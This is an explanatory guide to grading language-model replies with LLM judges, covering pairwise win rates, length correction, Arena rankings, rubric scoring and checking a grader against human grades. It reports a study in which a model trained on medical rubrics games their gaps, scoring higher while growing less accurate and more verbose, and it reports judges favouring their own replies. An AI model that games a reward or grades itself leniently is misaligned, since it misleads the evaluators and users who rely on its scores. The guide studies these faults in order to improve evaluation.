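Some expectations are unstated, though. A user who writes that their dog has just died and asks what to do with its medicine hasn't asked for sympathy, but most people would think less of a reply that offered none. In such cases, the evaluator can show several people pairs of replies that differ only in tone. Tone belongs in the grade if they consistently prefer one version, but not if they split almost evenly, as Soumik's two annotators did over formatting.

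## Comparing two replies instead

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence toast for a sister's wedding. No single reference response can represent every good toast, and a judge that grades toasts one at a time may give most of them 8 out of 10. In a *pairwise comparison*, the evaluator instead shows the judge the request and two toasts and asks which toast is better.

The prompt labels the replies A and B and tells the judge what to do if they are equally good. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tells the judge to pick a winner unless the replies are truly indistinguishable. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) offers a tie as an ordinary third option and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the replies.

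Judges can't always follow that last instruction. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and an early Claude 23.8%. When their verdicts were inconsistent, all three favoured the answer shown first. This was a hard test because the answers were similar. On more varied pairs, Jayarao and colleagues found that the small Qwen3 4B was consistent 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it.

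### From verdicts to a win rate

To grade one model, the evaluator can compare each of its replies with a baseline reply and count the wins:

win rate = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

Here is an invented result for 100 prompts, each judged in both orders. Like Zheng and colleagues, the evaluator treats conflicting verdicts as a tie.

| Winner with the candidate reply first | Winner with the baseline reply first | Prompts | Counts as |
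|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Candidate | 42 | win |
| Baseline | Baseline | 28 | loss |
| Tie | Tie | 6 | tie |
| Candidate | Baseline | 22 | tie |
| Baseline | Candidate | 2 | tie |

The win rate is 42 + 30/2 = 57%. If the evaluator had run only the comparisons with the candidate first, the win rate would have been 67% and the candidate would have seemed better than the baseline. With only the baseline-first comparisons, it would have been 47% and the candidate would have seemed worse.

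Leaving out the ties would give 42/70, or 60%, so the evaluator should say how the score counts them. The evaluator should also report the number of flipped verdicts, 24 here, because it shows how often the order decided the winner. With only 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a score of 57% doesn't establish that the model is better than the baseline.

### Ranking many models

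Grading the replies of 20 models to 100 prompts separately takes 2,000 judge calls. If each pair of replies is judged in both orders, comparing every model with one baseline takes 4,000 calls, and comparing every model with every other takes 38,000, because 20 models form 190 pairs. *SCAN* (2025) describes pairwise comparison as typically more reliable but rejects it because it takes so many calls. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it anyway, with several judges, which multiplies the number of calls.

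The *Bradley-Terry model* turns such results into a ranking. It gives each model a rating R, chosen so that the gaps between ratings best match the results. On the scale used for Elo ratings in chess, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

On the Elo scale, a model is expected to win 50% of comparisons against a model with the same rating, and 64% against one rated 100 points lower. Not every pair of models has to be compared directly, because their results against the same other models link their ratings.

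The ratings assume that a model that beats a stronger opponent will usually beat a weaker one too. Judges sometimes violate this assumption by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 10.8% of samples with Llama-3 8B as judge and 7.6% with the 70B version. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls the problem pervasive. Using a single baseline only hides it, because the judge never compares the tested models with each other.

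### Why single scores bunch together

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* shows how little single scores can reveal about which of two replies is better. Twelve judges scored pairs of replies to 5,000 prompts, one reply at a time and without a reference. The researchers checked whether the reply GPT-4 preferred had received the higher score. The table gives results for three of the judges.

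| Judge and scale | Preferred reply scored higher | Same score | Preferred reply scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale broke many ties, but InternLM broke them in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one. Scores also changed from run to run. Even the most consistent judges gave a reply its most common score only 70% to 80% of the time over ten runs.

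An evaluator who wants to keep single scores can make them finer by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose a judge gives one toast a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another toast the same scores with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the weighted averages are 8.2 and 7.8. Weighted scores were up to five points more accurate on average than ordinary ones at picking the preferred reply. This method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

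### A winner even when both replies are bad

When both replies are bad, one of them still wins, so a win rate doesn't show whether a model is good enough to use. One remedy is to ask separately whether each reply is acceptable.

A model's win rate also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In AlpacaEval, the small model Alpaca 7B won only 2.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, but it would win about half against an equally weak model. If the baseline is much stronger than all the tested models, they all score close to zero and are hard to tell apart. The evaluator should choose a baseline about as strong as the tested models, and compare win rates only if they come from the same baseline and judge.

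### Which method agrees better with people

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts on MT-Bench. When GPT-4 graded replies singly, they counted the reply with the higher grade as the winner. On first turns, pairwise verdicts matched the human ones 66% of the time and verdicts from single grades 60%, where guessing would give 33%. With ties left out, both methods reached 85% agreement, so the advantage of pairwise comparison came mainly from producing fewer ties.

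Direct comparison also did better in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. But people had already picked a winner for every pair, which disadvantages a method that produces many ties.

Tripathi and colleagues argue for grading each reply separately. They recorded which of two MT-Bench replies each judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing reply to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts. The table shows how often the rewrite reversed the judge's preference.

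| Judge | Single grades | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Part of this difference arises because single grades are coarse. A judge that gave every reply a 5 would never reverse a preference, but its grades would be useless for telling good replies from bad ones.

A second experiment answers this objection. The researchers used prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. One reply followed all three rules and the other broke at least one. Pairwise comparison and single grading both usually identified the better reply. When the researchers made the worse reply more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially if that reply broke only one or two rules. Single grades stayed about as accurate as before.

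When both replies followed every rule, the four judges gave them the same grade 85% to 93% of the time if they graded each reply separately. When they compared the replies directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. A judge forced to look for a difference may choose based on tone.

The evidence supports grading replies individually on requirements they either meet or fail, and comparing them in pairs when differences in quality are too small to show on a scale. But the evidence against pairwise comparison comes from four open judges from 2024, and the comparison with human judgments used GPT-4 in 2023. An evaluator with a newer judge should repeat the rewriting test on a few dozen pairs.

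### How AlpacaEval corrected for length

AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions and puts the tested model's reply and the baseline reply in random order. The judge returns a probability that the tested model's reply is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval at first did not correct for length because people in its data also tended to prefer longer replies. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long.

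They fitted a regression that explains the judge's preferences by three things:

probability of winning = σ(model + length + instruction)

The first term is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and the third adjusts for instructions that are easier or harder for the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer the tested model's reply is, but it levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the next hundred. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate.

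Suppose that for one instruction the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.7 and the instruction term is 0. The predicted chance of winning is σ(0.3), or 57%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was winning because its replies were longer.

To test the correction, the researchers told models to be brief or detailed. The table shows the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's normal replies.

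| Model | Brief | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo but left a wide range of scores for Claude 2.1. Some of that range may be justified, because a detailed reply can be more useful. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

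Developers could still influence the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) proposes comparing each reply with a baseline reply of similar length, which avoids estimating the effect of length afterwards.

### The benchmarks in 2026

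AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest. In April 2026, its leaderboard still used a GPT-4 version from November 2023 as both baseline and judge. As of May, nobody had changed the code for about a year, according to beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, a page that tracks the project's software. Some researchers still use AlpacaEval to test training methods on small models. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)* lists a method from May 2026 that raised a Llama-3.1 8B model's score from 24.1 to 27.9.

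Arena-Hard follows the same plan with harder prompts. In the original version, described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, GPT-4 uses a five-level scale to compare a model's replies to 500 prompts with those from a March 2023 version of GPT-4. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* describes a newer set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and another collection of real conversations.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the names count towards the ranking, which uses the Bradley-Terry model. In the ranking of late November 2026, summarised in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488. By the formula above, the leader would beat the 22nd model only about 56% of the time. Two points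 separated seventh place from tenth, which is too little to rank those models.

Human voters have position bias too. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favoured the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to its ranking formula. It offers a similar correction for style, but warns that length and quality may go together, for instance when a longer reply includes useful reasoning.

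Arena's openness to company submissions has caused other problems. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticise private testing, selective reporting and unequal access to data in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best result, that result is likely to be partly luck. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have disclosed that it had customised a version of Llama 4 for human preference.

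### Giving the judge a reference as well

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that would suit a ten-year-old. One reply is charming but claims that the sky reflects the sea. The other is drier but correctly explains that air scatters blue light more than red. The judge should compare the two replies because there are many good ways to explain this. A reference response can still help it spot the false claim.

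RefEval works this way and helped weak judges most. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, the benefit depended heavily on the kind of replies being compared. The table shows how often Qwen3 4B chose the better reply.

| Kind of pair | Plain prompt | With a reference | With reasoning, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
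| Safety | 84.2% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning tasks | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

The reference made no difference in ordinary chat, where the judge was already almost always right. The safety pairs were the only ones where the reference helped more than reasoning did.

Very small judges may not benefit from references. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, human-written references lowered the smallest Llama judge's agreement with people from 58.7% to 56.8%.

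An evaluator should therefore try a reasoning judge first and have a person check a sample of its verdicts. References are worth adding if the judge makes factual mistakes and someone can write reliable answers. They add little computation, but an expert may need an hour to write each one. For wedding toasts, the expert's fee is better spent on more prompts.

Even with a reference, the judge can still pick a winner when both replies wrongly name the sea as the cause. To prevent this, the evaluator can have the judge check each reply against the reference before comparing them. If only one is correct, it wins. If both are correct, the judge compares their clarity. If both are wrong, the evaluator records a failure for each, because a tie would give the tested model half a point for a false explanation.

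## Grading with rubrics and checklists instead

A pairwise verdict shows which reply is better, but a developer who wants to improve a model also needs to know what the model got wrong. A *rubric* splits the grade into separate criteria, and the judge decides whether the reply meets each one. A *checklist* is the simplest kind of rubric, in which every criterion counts equally.

Most rubrics work like TutorBench's, with positive points for things a reply should do and negative points for faults. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. With wᵢ points for criterion i, and rᵢ set to 1 if the reply fits it and 0 if not, the score is again

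Σ wᵢrᵢ / (sum of the positive points).

A reply that does everything right and commits no listed fault scores 1, and a bad enough reply scores below 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench keeps negative scores for single conversations, averages over all conversations, and only then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

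### Turning a reference response into six criteria

Suppose a user writes: "My flight from London to New York leaves at 11:00 on 10 July and takes eight hours. What's the local time when I land, and how do you work it out? Give me a couple of tips against jet lag too. No pills or supplements, and keep it under 80 words."

An expert writes this reference response: "You land at 14:00. The flight ends at 19:00 London time, and New York is five hours behind. Stay up until at least 21:00, and spend the afternoon outdoors. Central Park is lovely for a walk. Safe travels!"

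To make a rubric, the evaluator takes each detail of the reference and asks whether a reply without it would be worse for this user. The rubric keeps the arrival time and the working. The user asked for a couple of tips without specifying which, so the two in the reference are only examples. The rubric can leave out Central Park, the farewell and the 24-hour clock. The evaluator then rereads the request for conditions that the reference meets without mentioning, such as the ban on pills.

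Two candidates reply:

- Reply A: "2 pm. You take off at 6 am New York time, which is five hours behind London, and land eight hours later. Go to bed an hour later each night this week, and skip alcohol on the plane."
- Reply B: "You land at 16:00. The flight ends at 19:00 London time, and New York is three hours behind. Stay up until at least 21:00, spend the afternoon outdoors, and take melatonin. Central Park is lovely for a walk. Safe travels!"

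| Criterion | Points | Taken from | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the arrival time as 2 pm in New York | 5 | reference | yes | no |
| Shows correct working | 3 | reference | yes | no |
| Gives at least two sound tips that need no pills | 4 | both | yes | yes |
| Has fewer than 80 words | 2 | request | yes | yes |
| Recommends a pill or supplement | −4 | request | no | yes |
| Gives advice that makes jet lag worse, such as a long nap on arrival | −3 | neither | no | no |
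| **Score** | | | **1.00** | **0.14** |

Reply A gets full marks although neither of its tips appears in the reference. Word-overlap F1 would have ranked B higher, with 0.92 against 0.37 for A. A judge comparing each reply with the reference would probably notice the wrong time in B, but it might also mark A down for giving different tips.

The points reflect how much the evaluator thinks each item matters to this user, but overlapping criteria can distort this weighting. If the evaluator added "says that New York is five hours behind London", reply B would lose points for the same mistake a third time.

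An empty reply would also score 0.14, because it has fewer than 80 words. The evaluator can prevent this by giving the points for length only to replies that answer the question.

### How to count faults

Some rubrics add points for avoiding faults instead of subtracting points for committing them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add the points for criteria met to the points for faults avoided, then divide by the total of all points with the minus signs removed. Reply B then gets (4 + 2 + 3) / 21 = 0.43 instead of 0.14. For a single prompt, the two formulas always rank replies in the same order. Averages over many prompts can produce different rankings, because replies earn more points for avoiding faults on prompts with many negative criteria.

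*WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, uses a 23-criterion rubric whose zero is also misleading. Raw scores run from −58 to +92, and the benchmark converts them to a scale from 0% to 100%, so a reply with no net points gets 39%. The weights are deliberately uneven. One safety criterion adds 6 points for a pass and subtracts 5 for a failure, while a formatting failure subtracts 1, so good formatting can't make up for dangerous advice.

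Under HealthBench's formula, good marks on some criteria can make up for failures on others. A stricter rule is to pass a reply only if it meets every criterion. This suits tasks where one mistake ruins the result, but it makes long rubrics very hard to pass. If a reply has a 90% chance of meeting each of 11 independent criteria, it has a 31% chance of meeting them all (0.9¹¹).

Evaluators can also easily mix up which answer to a question should pass. *MultiChallenge* asks the judge one yes-or-no question per conversation and counts "yes" as a pass. But in the paper's own example, the user's girlfriend has a nut allergy and the question is whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts, so a good reply gets a "no". Evaluators should store the passing answer with each question and test the rubric on a reply known to be good.

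### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark in Chinese. Few evaluators can afford this, so many of them have a language model write the criteria instead.

The easiest way to generate a rubric is to show a model only the user's prompt, but judging with that rubric can be less accurate than judging without one. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two judges that wrote their own criteria. The judges had to pick the correct reply to a difficult question in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, and the reply people preferred in about 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena. The table gives their accuracy as percentages.

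| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, Arena pairs | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, Arena pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the prompt and sample replies | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| From differences between good replies | 67.6 | 66.4 | 56.9 | 66.3 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

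Writing criteria from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, both judges did worse than guessing. The researchers blame generic criteria that distract the judge. Ties may also have contributed, since most replies meet a criterion such as "explains the reasoning clearly", and two replies with equal scores have no winner.

Showing the model eight sample replies removed most of the damage, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench did clearly better than with no rubric. The fourth row shows an earlier method, *Chasing the Tail*, which compares pairs of good replies to find criteria that separate them. For the flight question, comparing a reply that gives two tips with one that gives nine might suggest the criterion "gives no more than three tips".

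Shen and colleagues' own method starts from eight sample replies and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet, so "gives tips against jet lag" might become "gives tips that suit a westward flight". It then removes duplicates and any criteria that favour a weak model's replies over a stronger model's. It gives less weight to criteria that tend to be met or missed together. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

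This worked in all four tests, but half the sample replies came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than either judge. The criteria may have given the judge correct answers it couldn't have found itself, much as a reference would. The filter also assumes that the stronger model writes the better reply, which won't always be true.

A model can also derive the criteria from a reference response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question with its reference and asked for 7 to 20 criteria in four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfall. The prompt described the reference as ideal but not necessarily complete. In one medical question, a patient's blood is too acidic and the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The full correction would be 780 units, but the reference advises starting with about 150.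 The essential criteria require the right formula and the dose of about 150, and a criterion marked important requires the reason for not giving the full amount at once.

These rubrics still need checking. In a chemistry example, the reference is one sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the model had to invent most of the criteria. The question contains the word "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and one criterion requires the reply to explain how immulcifiers work. Another criterion gives −1 point to the description "must not incorrectly assume" something about the acid, which, read literally, takes a point from replies that avoid the mistake.

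### Rubrics compared with reference-based scoring

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric is more useful than the reference it came from. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having GPT-4o mini grade each copy's replies and rewarding the better ones. Only the grading method differed between copies. They then scored each trained copy on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training, using the physicians' criteria.

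| How the judge graded during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating compared with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference | 35.9% |

The methods in the second and last rows use the same kind of information, so breaking the reference into criteria raised the score by about four points. A rubric written without the reference was no better than using the reference directly. The gap of 0.3 points doesn't support the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method is significantly better than reference-based scoring. The model that wrote the rubrics also mattered. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without the reference led to a score of 34.2%, close to the score with the physicians' rubrics.

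The test gives rubrics an advantage, because HealthBench grades with rubrics, and a model trained on one set of medical checklists may learn to satisfy another. In the main experiments, which included multiple-choice science questions, the gains over reference-based scoring were consistent but small. The experiment measures how well a grading method trains a model, not how often its grades are right.

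In a second experiment, judges rated about 3,000 expert-approved medical answers and worse versions of them, which a model had made by, for example, removing a warning or a dose. Judges of every size picked out the better answer more often with a rubric, and small judges improved most. Rubrics written without a reference also helped, but less. A checklist is good at detecting a missing warning but much worse at detecting a subtle error in a mathematical proof, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Shen and colleagues. The approved answers were probably also the references for the rubrics, which would make those answers easy to recognise.

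An evaluator can use a reference and a rubric together. In RAVEL's test on complete pieces of writing, the judge did best when it had both.

### HealthBench and the length of replies

HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, checks each reply against the criteria for that conversation. A longer reply has more chances to meet them, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model loses 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains as much for every 500 below. The penalty is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 questions from clinicians.

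| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Professional, unadjusted | 57.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Professional, adjusted | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

On HealthBench, the adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to last. Its replies averaged 2,313 characters, while GPT-6 Astra's averaged only 1,760.

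The original HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. OpenAI believes it is approaching a noise ceiling, where grading errors hide any further progress. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, left it out because the scores of eight models of varied strength were too hard to tell apart in a trial. The index kept HealthBench Professional, whose overall score hides large differences between kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 on communicating with patients but 56.3 on medical calculations.

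### One question per conversation

MultiChallenge has 273 conversations, and 69 of them test whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first message. In one, the user is organising a children's film festival and tells the model never to suggest films rated 15 or 18 in the UK. Several turns later, the user asks for historical films. The human author of each conversation wrote a question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone.

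The question makes the judge's task much easier. Judges who had it agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with only 36% when they read the whole conversation and decided for themselves whether the reply was good. At least three of six leading models had failed on every conversation in the test, so a judge of similar ability would often miss the same detail as the model it was grading.

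The best score was 41.4% in January 2025. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, now lists GPT-6.1 Sol first with 82.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7% and Muse Spark with 75.5%. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the first two is uncertain. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. Gupta and Siegel report in *MultiChallenge Update* that Scale Labs has replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous.

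*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) extends the idea to 452 spoken conversations, with several criteria for each and 1,712 in total. It also tests whether a model copes when speakers correct themselves halfway through a sentence. The leading models of 2025 had particular trouble with such corrections and with instructions that applied only under certain conditions. The grading doesn't use the audio of the replies, so it can't show whether a model followed an instruction to whisper.

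### Criteria that a program can check

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, contains only instructions that a program can check, like the word limit in the flight example. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), it has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, including required keywords, length limits and formatting rules.

Judges are surprisingly unreliable on these instructions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared 12 judges' verdicts on whether replies followed IFEval's instructions with the program's verdicts. The judges were right 81% to 91% of the time, and even GPT-5 got about one verdict in eleven wrong. An evaluator should therefore use a program for every criterion that a program can check and leave the rest to the judge. However, a program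 only checks whether a reply meets an instruction literally, so a reply that repeats a required keyword in a meaningless sentence still passes.

### Mistakes that judges make on single criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected about 53,000 cases in which a judge accepted a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which the flight rubric can illustrate:

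- The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them, for instance one tip instead of two.
- The judge fills in something the reply left out. It sees "2 pm" and assumes that the working must have been correct.
- The judge accepts something close. The reply says New York is "a few hours behind", and the judge counts this as correct working.

The weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the different kinds occurred in similar proportions. The first kind is the easiest to prevent, by splitting criteria until each covers only one requirement.

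A judge may also be more lenient with its own replies. Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge passed its own replies on criteria they had failed, and divided this by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but for most the difference was within the margin of error. When the criteria were tests that a computer program had to pass, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. This overstates the problem, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of these criteria and rarely passed another model's faulty code. It may also have repeated its own mistakes when judging, which isn't favouritism. The researchers found that judges were similarly lenient towards other models from their own family.

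On HealthBench, where the criteria leave more room for opinion, self-preference varied by model. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71, meaning it graded itself more harshly than it graded others. In the worst case, self-preference shifted a model's score by 10 points. The effect was stronger on negative criteria and on subjective topics such as communication. There was no objective answer key, so the study used the majority vote of five judges as the standard, and that majority can be wrong.

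On IFEval, judges showed much less self-preference when they graded with rubrics than when they compared responses in pairs. Taking a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

Voting helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary judges with two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All of them graded about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion that humans had also graded. The ordinary judges repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident mistakes and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about 50%.

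Some of these may not be mistakes. The human raters may have been wrong or followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention, in which case every judge that reads the criteria literally will disagree with them in the same way. Either way, agreement among five judges is poor evidence that a verdict matches what people would say. The evaluator should have a person check some of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

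### The cost of a rubric

A judge can grade against the whole rubric at once or take one criterion per request. Grading one model on HealthBench takes 5,000 requests with the whole rubric and 48,562 with one criterion at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises much less than the number of requests, and that the choice didn't change their main conclusions. Grading one criterion at a time keeps a good impression on one point from influencing the next, but Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges graded this way.

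The cheaper judges from the big AI companies cost 16 to 357 times as much as decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate than those judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But for most evaluators, the main expense is writing and checking the criteria. A rubric written for one prompt can't be reused for the next, and generic criteria such as "is concise" did worse in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiments because they missed what each prompt required.

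### What the criteria leave out

A response earns no marks for qualities that the rubric leaves out. For the two-sentence wedding toast, a rubric might require the sister's name, a mention of her husband and a good wish. A toast can meet all three requirements and still be too dull to read aloud.

Mahmoud and colleagues showed how far a rubric score and overall quality can diverge. They trained a small model to score well on medical rubrics, then had three leading models compare its replies with those from before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

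One possible reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a reply for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria about errors or unwanted content. A writer can list the facts a good reply should contain, but not every way a reply might be wrong or long-winded. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, putting 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content.

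This result comes from training against a rubric, which pushes a model to exploit every gap in it. A model that has never trained on similar rubrics has less opportunity, but developers do train on them, and a public benchmark gives them a reason to. The verdicts made without a rubric came from language models rather than physicians, so they only roughly measure real quality.

There are several ways to address the problem. OpenAI's length adjustment makes up for a missing criterion on conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding specific negative criteria and updating the rubric as new faults appear. Gunjal and colleagues have the judge read all the criteria and give one overall rating, which worked better in training than adding up the points. An overall rating lets the judge consider coherence and tone, but the evaluator can no longer see how the judge arrived at it.

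An evaluator can keep the rubric scores and look for gaps in the rubric by having a judge compare some of the scored replies in pairs without using it. When the judge prefers the reply with fewer points, a person should read both. If that reply is better, the reason could become a new criterion, and the evaluator would have to regrade every model after adding it.

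## Testing the grader before relying on its scores

Published error rates for graders come from other people's prompts, references and tested models, so evaluators should measure a grader's errors on their own task before relying on it.

### Grading a sample by hand

1. Sort the prompts by kind of task and draw a sample of replies from each category, including replies from every tested model.
2. Have at least two people grade each reply without seeing the reference or the judge's verdict. They can look up facts or solve the problem themselves.
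3. In each category, compute how often the judge accepts the good replies and rejects the bad ones, and how often people agree with each other.
4. Read every reply on which the judge and the people disagree, and write down the cause.
5. Fix the prompt or the references, then measure again on replies that played no part in the fix. Repeat the check after any later change of judge, prompt or references.

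An overall agreement rate can hide a category in which the judge is useless, as it did when GPT-4o graded answers to questions it had got wrong itself. But the rates for small categories are imprecise. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of 30 replies, the margin of error is about 14 points, and with 100 replies it is still about 8.

Some of a grader's faults show up before anyone grades replies by hand. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They first looked for missing scores, scores outside the scale and judges that gave every reply the same score. Their checks found replies that had been cut off midway, and one judge that flagged invented facts where no other judge did.

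DeShong and colleagues propose a final stage, which they have not yet carried out, where they would keep a judge if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. With a small sample, a bad judge can pass this test because the margins of error are wide. Setting the lowest acceptable agreement in advance is safer.

Reading the disagreements shows what to fix. Thakur and colleagues sorted the mistakes in 900 trivia answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were incomplete. For example, an incomplete answer to a question about the Tudor monarchs lists "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. An evaluator who finds this pattern should tell the judge how complete an answer has to be.

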